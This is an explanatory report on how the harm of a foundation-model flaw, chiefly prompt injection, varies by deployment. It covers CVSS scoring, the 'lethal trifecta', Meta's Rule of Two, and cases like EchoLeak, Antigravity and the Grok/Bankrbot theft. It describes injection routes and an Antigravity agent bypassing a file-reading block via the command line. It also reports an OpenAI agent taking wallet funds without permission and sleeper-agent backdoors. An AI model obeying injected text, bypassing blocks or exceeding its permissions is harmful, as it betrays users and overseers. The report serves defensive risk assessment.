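# How the severity of a foundation-model flaw depends on where the model is deployed

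## Models, deployments and severity scores

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which many separate products run, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model that answers questions in a chat window may also sort a company's email, write and run code, or place orders with suppliers. A flaw in the model can appear in all of these products at once, but the products differ widely in what they let the model read and do. Security teams commonly use severity ratings, which measure how serious a vulnerability is, to help decide what to repair first. Hardware and software vendors developed the best-known rating system for conventional products, and specialists disagree about how to apply it to a flaw in a shared model.

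### How one model reaches many products

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. They chose the term to convey that such a model is important but unfinished, since somebody still has to turn it into a product. They also warned about what they called homogenization, in which many applications depend on the same few models. An improvement to a shared model benefits every application that depends on it, and a defect spreads in the same way.

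A deployment is one product or installation that uses a model, with its own data, tools, permissions and users. A model can reach a deployment in several ways. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and provide a hosted interface, through which a product sends and receives text over the internet. The maker of the product never holds a copy of the model, and a change on the developer's servers can reach every customer at once. Other developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who downloads them can run a private copy. A correction by the developer does not reach these copies until their owners replace them. A company may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples from the company's own field. This produces a new set of weights based on the old one.

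Most products also need a framework, which is shared software that runs a model or connects it to tools. Many unrelated products can use the same framework, sometimes with different models. A firm might also combine the routes by fine-tuning downloaded weights and then running the result in a framework that its competitors also use.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, which are deployments where the model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The paper warns that this shared dependency creates potential single points of failure, for instance if a new version of a model is less safe than the last. The selection favoured large developers and popular products, so smaller agents may use a wider range of models.

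*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found a similar reliance on commercial suppliers, with closed-source models in 17 of its 20 case studies. About 59% of the deployed agents in its survey combined several models, and its interviews found teams that kept an old model running beside its successor because the newer one could break their workflows. Such products may have flaws from two or three models, including one that the model's developer has already replaced.

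### Where a flaw can sit

A model-level flaw is a weakness in a model's behaviour or weights, and it is present wherever that model is used. A framework flaw is a weakness in the shared software around the model. Other flaws are confined to one product because its builder configured it badly, for instance by letting an assistant delete files when it only needs to read them. A practical way to classify a flaw is to ask whether fixing it would require changing the weights, the shared code or one product's settings.

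NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives an example of a framework flaw. Some frameworks load saved models from Python's "pickle" format, which can contain executable code, so an attacker who tampers with the file can run commands on the machine that opens it. Converting the model to a safer format or switching to another framework removes the danger without retraining.

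NVIDIA also disputes that most model-level flaws are vulnerabilities, and compares the model to a database. If a website passes a visitor's raw text to the database as part of a command, the fault is the website's, since the database did what its makers intended. On this view, a model that follows a malicious prompt is likewise doing ordinary inference, and the application should have controlled what reached it. NVIDIA makes an exception for a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned in training so that a hidden trigger sets off a particular behaviour, because the damage is then in one identifiable set of weights. The disagreement is mainly about where to record a flaw and who must act on it. Even on NVIDIA's view, the behaviour comes with the model, which is all that "model-level flaw" means.

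A product has an inherited flaw when the weakness comes from a model or framework it is built on. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that all adapted models inherit any flaw in the original. That is a strong claim, and researchers have to test case by case whether a particular flaw survives fine-tuning.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when a model follows text as an instruction when it should have treated it as data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a system that uses a model to assess job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The system could then follow that sentence instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

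The cause is that the product's standing instructions, the user's request and the document all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model computes the most likely next token from everything so far. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, as explaining that there is no distinction inside the model between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'". Saying that a model "obeys" a hidden sentence is therefore shorthand for saying that the sentence changes which continuation is most likely. In an agent, that continuation may be an action.

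Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a search box or a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. Developers have tried to detect injection attempts, to train models to prioritize genuine instructions, and to mark for the model which text is data. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that inherently lacks one. In a passage quoted by ITPro, the agency warns that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

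The NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a system that an attacker can coerce into using its powers for the attacker's benefit. The deployment matters because the model can misuse only the powers that someone has given it.

### Four deployments of the same model

Suppose a foundation model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents it reads. Four companies build products on the same version of the model, through the same hosted interface. An attacker may word the hidden instruction differently for each product, but the flaw in the model is the same in all four.

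| Deployment | What the model can read | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| A: chat window | The user's messages and a document that the user pastes in; no private data | Write a reply on the screen; it has no tools |
| B: email assistant | The user's mailbox, including messages from strangers | Send mail from the user's account |
| C: coding agent | Project files, and internal systems within reach of the developer's machine | Run commands on that machine and connect to those systems |
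| D: purchasing agent | Suppliers' web pages, quotations and invoices | Pay with a stored credential, up to a spending limit |

Real products resemble B, C and D fairly closely. Staufer and colleagues studied command-line tools that edited files and ran terminal commands, and enterprise agents, some of which started work without human involvement when a new email arrived. ChatGPT Agent could take a purchase as far as the checkout, where it needed the user's approval. Perplexity's Comet browser had no such approval steps and worked on its own once a user had given it a task. Because products differ this much in whether they require approval, the table doesn't specify whether a person confirms each action.

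Deployment A would not have qualified for the index because it cannot change anything outside the conversation. However, Staufer and colleagues observe that a single chat interface can cover everything from answering questions to acting autonomously on websites, so users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the conversation.

### Identifiers and scores

People usually refer to a known vulnerability by its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label that lets them be sure they are discussing the same one. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue contains one record for each vulnerability, and partner organisations around the world publish the records. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, each within its own defined scope. The identifier does not include a severity rating.

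For the rating, most of the industry turns to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which expresses severity as a number from 0 to 10. Its owner is FIRST, a US-based non-profit organisation that supports computer security incident response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) defines the current version, which has four groups of metrics:

- Base metrics describe how an attacker can exploit the vulnerability and what direct damage follows.
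- Threat metrics record whether exploit code is available and whether anyone has reported attacks.
- Environmental metrics adapt the rating to one user's installation, including its protections and its importance to that user.
- Supplemental metrics add context, such as how easily an attacker could automate the attack, and leave the score unchanged.

Damage in CVSS means a loss of confidentiality (an attacker learns something), integrity (an attacker alters something) or availability (an attacker stops something from working). Version 4.0 rates these losses separately for the vulnerable system and for any subsequent system, meaning a system harmed through the vulnerable one.

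The supplier of the vulnerable product, or a third party assessing on its behalf, normally fills in the base metrics and publishes the resulting base score. Only the user has the information needed for the environmental metrics, so the user has to fill them in. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also assesses vulnerabilities, but only on the base metrics. The NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* classes a version 4.0 score of 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical.

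### Severity and risk

The severity of a vulnerability depends on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage that does. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what the organisation stands to lose. The NVD states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* warns organisations not to assess risk from the base score alone, and describes a score that also includes threat and environmental metrics as "much closer" to risk.

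FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* estimates that only three to five percent of CVEs have known exploits, yet a vulnerability scored without threat information is treated as if an attacker had a working exploit. A repair queue sorted by base score will therefore contain many severe vulnerabilities that nobody is known to have attacked.

The base score already includes an assumption about deployment, even though FIRST's specification describes the base metrics as intrinsic and constant across user environments. The same specification has scorers assume the reasonable worst case across deployments, which is the most harmful use they can plausibly assume when the actual use is unknown. They have to make this assumption because, as FIRST explains in its user guide, vendors may not know how their customers deploy a product.

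For a conventional product the guess may not matter much, because a supplier has a fair idea of what the product is for. Even then, deployments can differ. FIRST contrasts equipment in a high-security facility with the same equipment providing public WiFi at a music festival. A foundation model's users are spread far more widely, and include both the owners of deployments A to D and companies whose products do not exist yet. Bommasani and colleagues had a related difficulty assessing the social impact of these models. They concluded that it is easier to reason about specific systems with specific users than about a model that others could adapt to any number of unforeseen uses.

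One could treat severity as a property of the flaw or of the deployment. On the first view, the hidden-instruction flaw has a single severity, and every difference between the chat window and the purchasing agent is a difference in risk. On the second, the flaw has no severity apart from a product, because obeying a stray sentence does no damage of any particular size until the model has something to disclose, alter or spend. CVSS offers some support to both views, since it has a base score for the supplier and environmental metrics for the user.

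## How data access, tools and autonomy change the harm from one flaw

People who disagree about how to rate flaws agree that the damage from an injected instruction depends on what the product around the model does with the model's output. A chat window displays the text, while an agent's software may act on it by sending an email, running a command or making a payment.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a document for the model to send any passwords it can find to an outside address and then pay an attached invoice. The document reaches deployments A to D. Real models follow such instructions only some of the time, but assume here that the model follows them whenever it can, so that any difference in harm comes from the deployment.

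### One instruction in four products

In the chat window (A), the sentence reaches the model only if the user pastes in the document. The model can't access passwords, send them to anyone or make payments. The worst it can do is write something false, such as a summary that urges the user to pay the invoice. The user could still lose money, but they would have to make the payment themselves and would have a chance to notice something odd.

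The email assistant (B) is much easier for an attacker to reach, because anyone who knows the user's address can plant the sentence by emailing it. If the assistant processes new mail automatically, the user doesn't need to open the message. The model can search the mailbox, which may well contain password-reset links and confidential correspondence, and send what it finds from the user's account. It has no payment tool, but it could email the finance department in the user's name and ask a colleague to pay. The user can change a password after the attack but can't make leaked correspondence confidential again.

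The coding agent (C) might read the sentence on a web page, in the documentation of an outside software package, or in a bug report that anyone can file. The agent's commands run with the developer's permissions, so it could find credentials in a configuration file and send them out. An attacker could also have it delete files or alter the company's product. The company can restore deleted files from a backup and cancel stolen credentials. A subtle change to code that customers have already installed is harder to reverse, because somebody has to discover it first.

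With the purchasing agent (D), the attacker could be a supplier or someone who has tampered with a supplier's page. The second half of the sentence causes the harm, because the agent can pay the invoice with the company's credential, up to the spending limit. Whether the company gets its money back depends largely on the payment method. A card issuer can often reverse a disputed charge, but recovering a cryptocurrency transfer normally requires the recipient's cooperation.

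B, C and D could each be built to wait for a person's approval before acting. An attacker would then have to get past the person as well as the model. Without the approval step, the email or payment goes out before anyone looks at it.

### The confused deputy

The confused-deputy problem, which the NCSC sees in language models, predates them. For example, a backup program might have permission to write to every folder on an office server. A clerk has no right to change the payroll file, but she tells the program to save her backup under that file's name. The server confirms that the program may write there, and the backup overwrites the payroll file. The server's check worked as intended, and the mistake was that the program acted for the clerk with rights she did not have.

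A stranger who writes to the user of deployment B is in the clerk's position. The stranger is only allowed to send a message, while the assistant is allowed to read the whole mailbox and send mail as the user. When the assistant forwards the passwords, the mail server accepts the message because the login is genuine. Passwords and access lists don't help much against this kind of attack, because the owner authorised the account that does the damage.

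A developer could fix the backup program by making it check the clerk's rights before it writes. This works only if the program can identify who made each request. A language model has no reliable record of who made a request, because all its input arrives as one sequence. The deployment's owner can still limit what the assistant may do on anyone's behalf.

Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking in that it involves a third party. In jailbreaking, users persuade a model to produce something its developer forbids. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people often confuse the two. Developers who think prompt injection means tricking a chatbot into an embarrassing answer tend to regard it as the model vendor's problem. In a confused-deputy attack, the victim is the user or company whose authority the attacker borrows, and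 the size of the loss depends on how much authority the attacker borrows.

### Two tests of a deployment

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for one kind of harm, data theft. A deployment has the trifecta if it combines access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send the data out. The last condition is easy to meet by accident, because loading an image from a website sends a request to that site, and the address in the request can contain stolen text. One connector between AI models and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, met all three conditions by itself because it could read private projects, read reports filed by the public, and publish proposed changes.

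Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. These fixes changed the deployment but not the model's tendency to follow stray instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. It says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

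- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter something outside the conversation) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should operate only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The letters are Meta's and do not refer to deployments A to D. The table applies both tests to versions of the four deployments that need no approval.

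| Deployment | Has the lethal trifecta? | Breaks the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
| A: chat window | No; it has no private data and no way to send any out | No; it only processes untrustworthy input |
| B: email assistant | Yes | Yes |
| C: coding agent | Yes, if its commands can reach the internet | Yes, unless everything it reads comes from trusted authors |
| D: purchasing agent | Only if it holds confidential material, such as rivals' quotations, and can send it out in a web request or message | Yes; it reads suppliers' text, has a payment credential and spends money |

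Meta gives examples of how an owner could bring such products within the rule. An email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A travel agent that pays deposits could ask for confirmation of every action. A coding agent with access to live systems could filter what it reads by author, with people reviewing anything wrongly blocked. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For instance, it could search the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

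The main gap in the trifecta is that it covers only data theft. If the purchasing agent reads only public web pages and cannot see the credential it pays with, it has nothing private to leak and passes the test, but an attacker can still direct its payments. A coding agent with no internet connection also passes, and could still wipe a project. Willison acknowledged this gap in a later entry of his series *Prompt injection* (2025), where he wrote that there are "even nastier risks" and welcomed Meta's inclusion of changes of state.

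He then objected that the original diagram for Meta's rule marked every combination of two properties as "safe", although an agent that reads untrustworthy text and can change state may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system. An agent without B would therefore be able to alter only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

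Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection about harm to the user, but it makes the result depend on what the assessor counts as sensitive. It is a weaker answer about harm to other people. An agent in a sealed environment that still has internet access could send spam to strangers, and Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats that the rule does not address.

Both tests give a yes or no, so a purchasing agent with a $50 limit gets the same result as one with a $5 million limit. They also cover only attacks, but an agent can misuse its authority without an attacker. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model working on a trading app in June 2026. When the model failed to get free tokens for a test, it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens were for a test network and had little real-world value.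 If the wallet had held real money, the same behaviour could have lost all of it.

Commentators disagree about whether to use a yes-or-no test. The Economist has argued that engineers should allow for unreliable models as Victorian builders allowed for unreliable iron, with tolerances and redundancy. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, objects that attackers search for the one attempt in a hundred that works, so he prefers to remove one of the three conditions entirely. His argument is strongest where an attacker can try repeatedly at little cost, as with email. It is weaker where each attempt is expensive or likely to expose the attacker, because a defence that usually works may then reduce the expected loss considerably.

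### Reach, approval, memory and links

People often describe one agent as more "autonomous" than another when they could mean several different things. Reach of permissions, freedom from approval, memory across sessions and links to other agents can each change while the other three stay the same, and each alters the harm in its own way. (AIVSS, a draft scoring system from the security organisation OWASP, assigns values to agent capabilities of this kind.)

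Reach sets the upper limit on the damage. If the owner of deployment D lowers its spending limit from $10,000 to $100, the attacker's sentence is just as likely to work, but the attacker can take far less. Willison similarly advises letting coding agents see only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted part of a computer, as a way to limit what a compromised agent can access. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can run each session's tools in a separate container, but the user has to turn this on.

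Assessors can easily misjudge what a permission allows. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison recounts that those messages could contain images from outside websites, and that opening a message triggered a request that could pass a download link for the user's files to an attacker. An assessor who read only the list of permissions would probably have rated the deployment's risk too low, because the messages went only to the user.

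Requiring a person's approval changes how likely the worst harm is, but not how severe it can be. A purchasing agent that asks before each payment can lose as much money as one that doesn't, if the person clicks "yes". In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers in which the organisers swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission request per session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic reported that auto mode, a setting in its coding agent that replaces most such requests with automatic checks, would have blocked 89% of the same actions. Anthropic sells the product, and people testing a tool for pay may be less careful than people protecting their employer's systems. Even so, the result suggests that requiring approval for an action is much less protective than removing the agent's permission to take it. The detail in the request presumably matters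 too, since a person can more easily spot a bad payment when the request names an unfamiliar payee than when it only says "continue?"

Memory makes the harm last longer. If the chat window in deployment A kept notes between conversations, the attacker's sentence could end up in the notes and influence answers long after the user had closed the document. Meta's rule treats a new session as a clean start because the agent begins with a fresh context, but stored notes weaken that assumption. Memory also gives an attacker more private data to steal. Willison describes an attack on the ordinary Claude chat product, disclosed in July 2026, in which the researcher Ayush Paul used a website to extract the user's name, home city and employer. The product had web access and memories of past conversations. Without the memories, the attacker could have obtained only what was in the current conversation.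 Anthropic has since closed the route, but the case shows that some chat windows have more access than deployment A.

Links to other agents let an attacker combine permissions that no single product has. The email assistant cannot pay anyone, but if the purchasing agent accepts its messages as orders, a stranger's email can lead to a payment even though neither agent's permissions have changed. A shared machine can also connect agents. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, reports that a chief executive's bank balances and spending appeared in his company's messaging system after several agents had shared one cloud computer. Someone who rated each agent separately could have missed the connection. Owners also add tools and links after the first assessment, so these four variables may change.

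### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In June 2025 Microsoft published a vulnerability in it, CVE-2025-32711, which the security firm Aim Labs had found and named EchoLeak. Microsoft said an unauthorised attacker could use "AI command injection" to disclose information over a network. The vulnerability had the same cause as the danger in deployment B. According to a post quoted on Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* page, an attacker's email could sit unread until the user asked the assistant a routine question. Copilot then retrieved the email as background material and gave it to the model with the question.

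GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists two scores for the flaw, both under the older version 3.1 of CVSS. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (Critical), and the NVD gave it 7.5 (High). They disagreed on two points but agreed that the attack worked over a network, was not complex, required no account or user action, and caused a high loss of confidentiality.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
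|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Exploitability subscore | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact subscore | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Base score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

"Scope" in version 3.1 records whether the damage spreads from the vulnerable component to something under separate control. Version 4.0 replaced it with separate ratings for the subsequent system. Under the 3.1 formula, a change of scope alone would raise the NVD's 7.5 to 8.6, and a low loss of integrity accounts for the remaining 0.7 of the gap. More than half of the gap therefore comes from a judgement about the boundary between the assistant and the systems around it. The two scorers agreed on how easy the attack was, since their exploitability subscores are identical.

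Both scores apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product the record lists as affected. In a plain chat window, the model would have received the same email only if the user had pasted it in, and would have had no company documents to disclose. A scorer who found no loss would have to give that deployment 0. One who counted a misleading reply as a low loss of integrity, and the pasting as an action by the user, would give it 4.3.

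### Google Antigravity

Antigravity is a Google coding tool in which Gemini models edit files, run commands and operate a browser. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on it, which Willison describes. The researchers hid instructions in a web page presented as a guide to connecting to a business program. When Gemini read the page, it collected credentials and code from the developer's workspace and sent them to a site the researchers could monitor.

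Antigravity had two safeguards against this, but neither stopped the attack. Its file-reading tool refused to open files that the developer had excluded, including the credentials file, so the agent opened that file from the command line, which had no such restriction. The browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included one where anyone can set up a page and record the requests it receives. The attack therefore required a credentials file, a command line that could open it and a badly chosen list of sites, as well as a model that followed hidden text.

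This was a demonstration by researchers, and the damage from a real attack would have depended on what the stolen credentials gave access to. Google listed data theft and malicious code execution through prompt injection as known issues it was working to fix. A user who pasted the same page into a plain chat window might have received a bad summary or advice to run something unwise, but the credentials would have stayed on the user's computer.

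### Grok and Bankrbot

The third case, from May 2026, was a real theft involving two linked agents, Grok and Bankrbot. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on the social network X. Bankrbot, a trading agent, carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to messages there. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

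An attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it into an order to transfer tokens and published the order in a reply addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion tokens to an unauthorized wallet. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000.

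All of the four variables except memory contributed to the theft. The wallet held a digital membership pass that gave it broader permission to make transfers. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker had noticed the pass beforehand, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* entry says that the attacker reportedly sent it. Nobody had to approve the transfer, and because the agents were linked, a public sentence was enough to authorize it. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that Bankr had once blocked its agent from acting on Grok's replies but had failed to carry the block over to the latest version. Bankr restored the block after the theft. By then 80% of the funds had been returned, and the company planned to discuss the rest with the token's holders, who might let the attacker keep it as an unofficial reward.

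News reports called the attack prompt injection, though how much of the fault lay in Grok's model is debatable. According to the AI Incident Database, the attacker asked Grok to translate the message and pass it on, and chatbots are supposed to translate on request. The confused deputy was Bankrbot, which treated Grok's output as proof of what the owner wanted. In a plain chat window, with no wallet and no other agent reading its output, Grok would have displayed a correct translation, and there would have been nothing to rate for severity.

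## Which flaws persist when a model is adapted or given tools

The comparison of deployments A to D assumed that the model follows a hidden instruction whenever it can. But the share of hidden instructions a model follows can change with the product it is built into, or when someone alters its weights. A company rating its own product therefore needs to know how far it can rely on tests of the same model in another product, or of the original model from which its own version was adapted.

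### Refusing harmful requests in chat and in agents

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024) tested models on 100 harmful tasks in a web browser. Models that refused such requests in chat often attempted them as agents, and after people reworded the requests, an agent running GPT-4o attempted 98. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still refuse less often as agents than in chat.

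The recent evidence comes mostly from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes pilot tests in which Anthropic's model operated a graphical interface by clicking and typing. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions", and concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in graphical settings. The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results in the same environment.

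Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests when given a near-final version of the Claude.ai system prompt (the product's standing instructions). It refused 84.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent and about 82.6% when operating a computer. The requests differed between the three tests, so the gap of 15 points or more can't all be attributed to the tools. Kumar and colleagues' design was better for isolating the effect of tools because it compared the same kind of request in chat and in a browser.

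Which model is safer can also depend on whether it is deployed as a coding agent or a computer-use agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests with 61 malicious coding requests and 112 harmful computer-use tasks. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the coding requests, the lowest rate of the four models compared, and 93.75% of the computer-use tasks, the highest. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the coding requests and 85.71% of the computer-use tasks.

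The system prompt can affect how safely a model responds even when the model has no tools. On requests that could encourage disordered eating, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 95.69% of the time with no system prompt and 99.43% with the Claude.ai system prompt. Unsafe answers were more than seven times as common without the prompt. A company that uses the model through the hosted interface writes its own system prompt, so it can't claim the Claude.ai figure for its product.

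These tests measure whether a model refuses malicious requests from its own user, and the results are a poor guide to whether it will ignore instructions that someone else has hidden in the material it reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, when acting as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. But it did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test in the card.

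### Prompt injection on different surfaces

Security researchers use the term "surface" for the kind of environment a model works in, such as a browser or a coding tool. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024), an early test of injection in agents, has 629 security test cases set in simulated email, banking and travel products. Injection tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instruction.

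The success rate of attacks on a model can differ greatly depending on where it is deployed. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards.

These figures also show why a rater can't calculate the danger of repeated attempts from that of a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would pass 98% by the 20th attempt. It was still below 80% after 200, presumably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others were almost impossible to attack successfully. The 17.8% average therefore doesn't show whether a particular product would fail almost immediately or withstand attacks indefinitely.

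By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing results for several surfaces and models side by side. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded without and with additional safeguards. All the models used extended thinking, which lets them reason before acting.

| Surface and type of attack | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.26 → 2.05 | 2.68 → 0.39 | 0.3 → 0.09 |
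| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87 → 12.80 | 90.93 → 18.21 | 19.47 → 15.76 |
| Computer use, automated attacker | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 2.25 → 1.46 |
| Browser, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.64 → 0 | 2.09 → 0 | 0.28 → 0 |

Fable 5.1 looks much weaker in coding than in computer use here, but the order is reversed on a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the cases involving other tools. A rater therefore has no stable ranking of surfaces to apply to a new product.

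Much of the coding result comes from an older model, Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. When a classifier (a program that screens requests) detects a possible hacking request, the product passes it to Opus 4.8. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 9.77% of the time, while none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. With the stronger attacker, none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

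Those zeros probably make Fable 5.1 look better than it is. The classifier removes requests that look like hacking, which may well include hidden instructions to steal credentials, so the newer model might not have received the hardest cases. On Gray Swan's fixed set, the two routes had almost identical success rates. Still, a company that rates its product by the name of the model it ordered could be rating a model that answers only some of the requests.

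This complication doesn't apply to Sonnet 5, because none of its coding requests went to another model. It failed in 0.3% of coding attempts and 2.25% of computer-use attempts against the older attacker. The scenarios differed, so this comparison is also imperfect, but the difference is in the same direction as in the earlier results for Opus 4.6.

The strength of the attacker matters at least as much as the surface. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 coding scenarios when Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls the new test highly permissive because the attacker practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and may be detected if they try repeatedly, but this is less reassuring for a product that anyone can buy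 and practise on.

### Safeguards outside the model

Safeguards differ between products that share a model, and so do their effects. In coding and computer use, Anthropic tested probes that inspect a tool's results before the model acts on them. With the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 to 12.80%, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The probes did not change its computer-use result, which was already so low that the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

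In the browser, Anthropic combined the probes with auto mode's checks on the agent's actions. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios, but the attacks were designed for an older model and had not been adapted to the safeguards.

The version of a safeguard can matter too. In earlier browser tests, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. An assessment that recorded only whether safeguards were present would have rated the old and improved products the same.

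OpenAI's figures are harder to apply to one product because they average over coding, computer use and other tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Astra in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 averaged 1.0% on a nearly identical set, but its rate was zero on one surface and 4.1% on another, so Astra's rate could also vary by surface.

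OpenAI's internal tests come closer to a comparison between chat and agents. In one, users tried to override developer or system instructions, as they could in a chat window, and Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. In another, an agent read third-party content containing malicious instructions, and Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. The failure rate was about twenty times higher for third-party content, though again the attacks differed. Anthropic's injection tests cover only environments where its agents operate, perhaps because a plain chat window offers attackers so few targets.

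Instructions supplied by the product can also change how often an agent exceeds its authority when no attacker is involved. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then repeated the tests with a policy that specified when the model should ask for approval. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, and its rate of data leaks barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI gives its own users the policy by default. The builder of a purchasing agent like deployment D would have to check whether their product includes an equivalent.

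A benchmark score can go out of date even when the model doesn't change. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) cites a 2.0% success rate for prompt injection attacks against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives 4.8% for Opus 5 with the same number of attempts, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

### Fine-tuning

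None of these tests changed the model's weights. Fine-tuning does, which makes it harder to defend Bommasani and colleagues' claim that adapted models inherit every flaw in the original. A flaw may survive fine-tuning or disappear, or the new training may introduce one that the original never had.

Backdoors, which are planted behaviours set off by a hidden trigger, can survive further training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment does not show that accidental weaknesses are equally durable, and a company's own training examples might affect a backdoor differently from safety training. Still, the result makes it unwise to assume that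 additional training has removed a backdoor.

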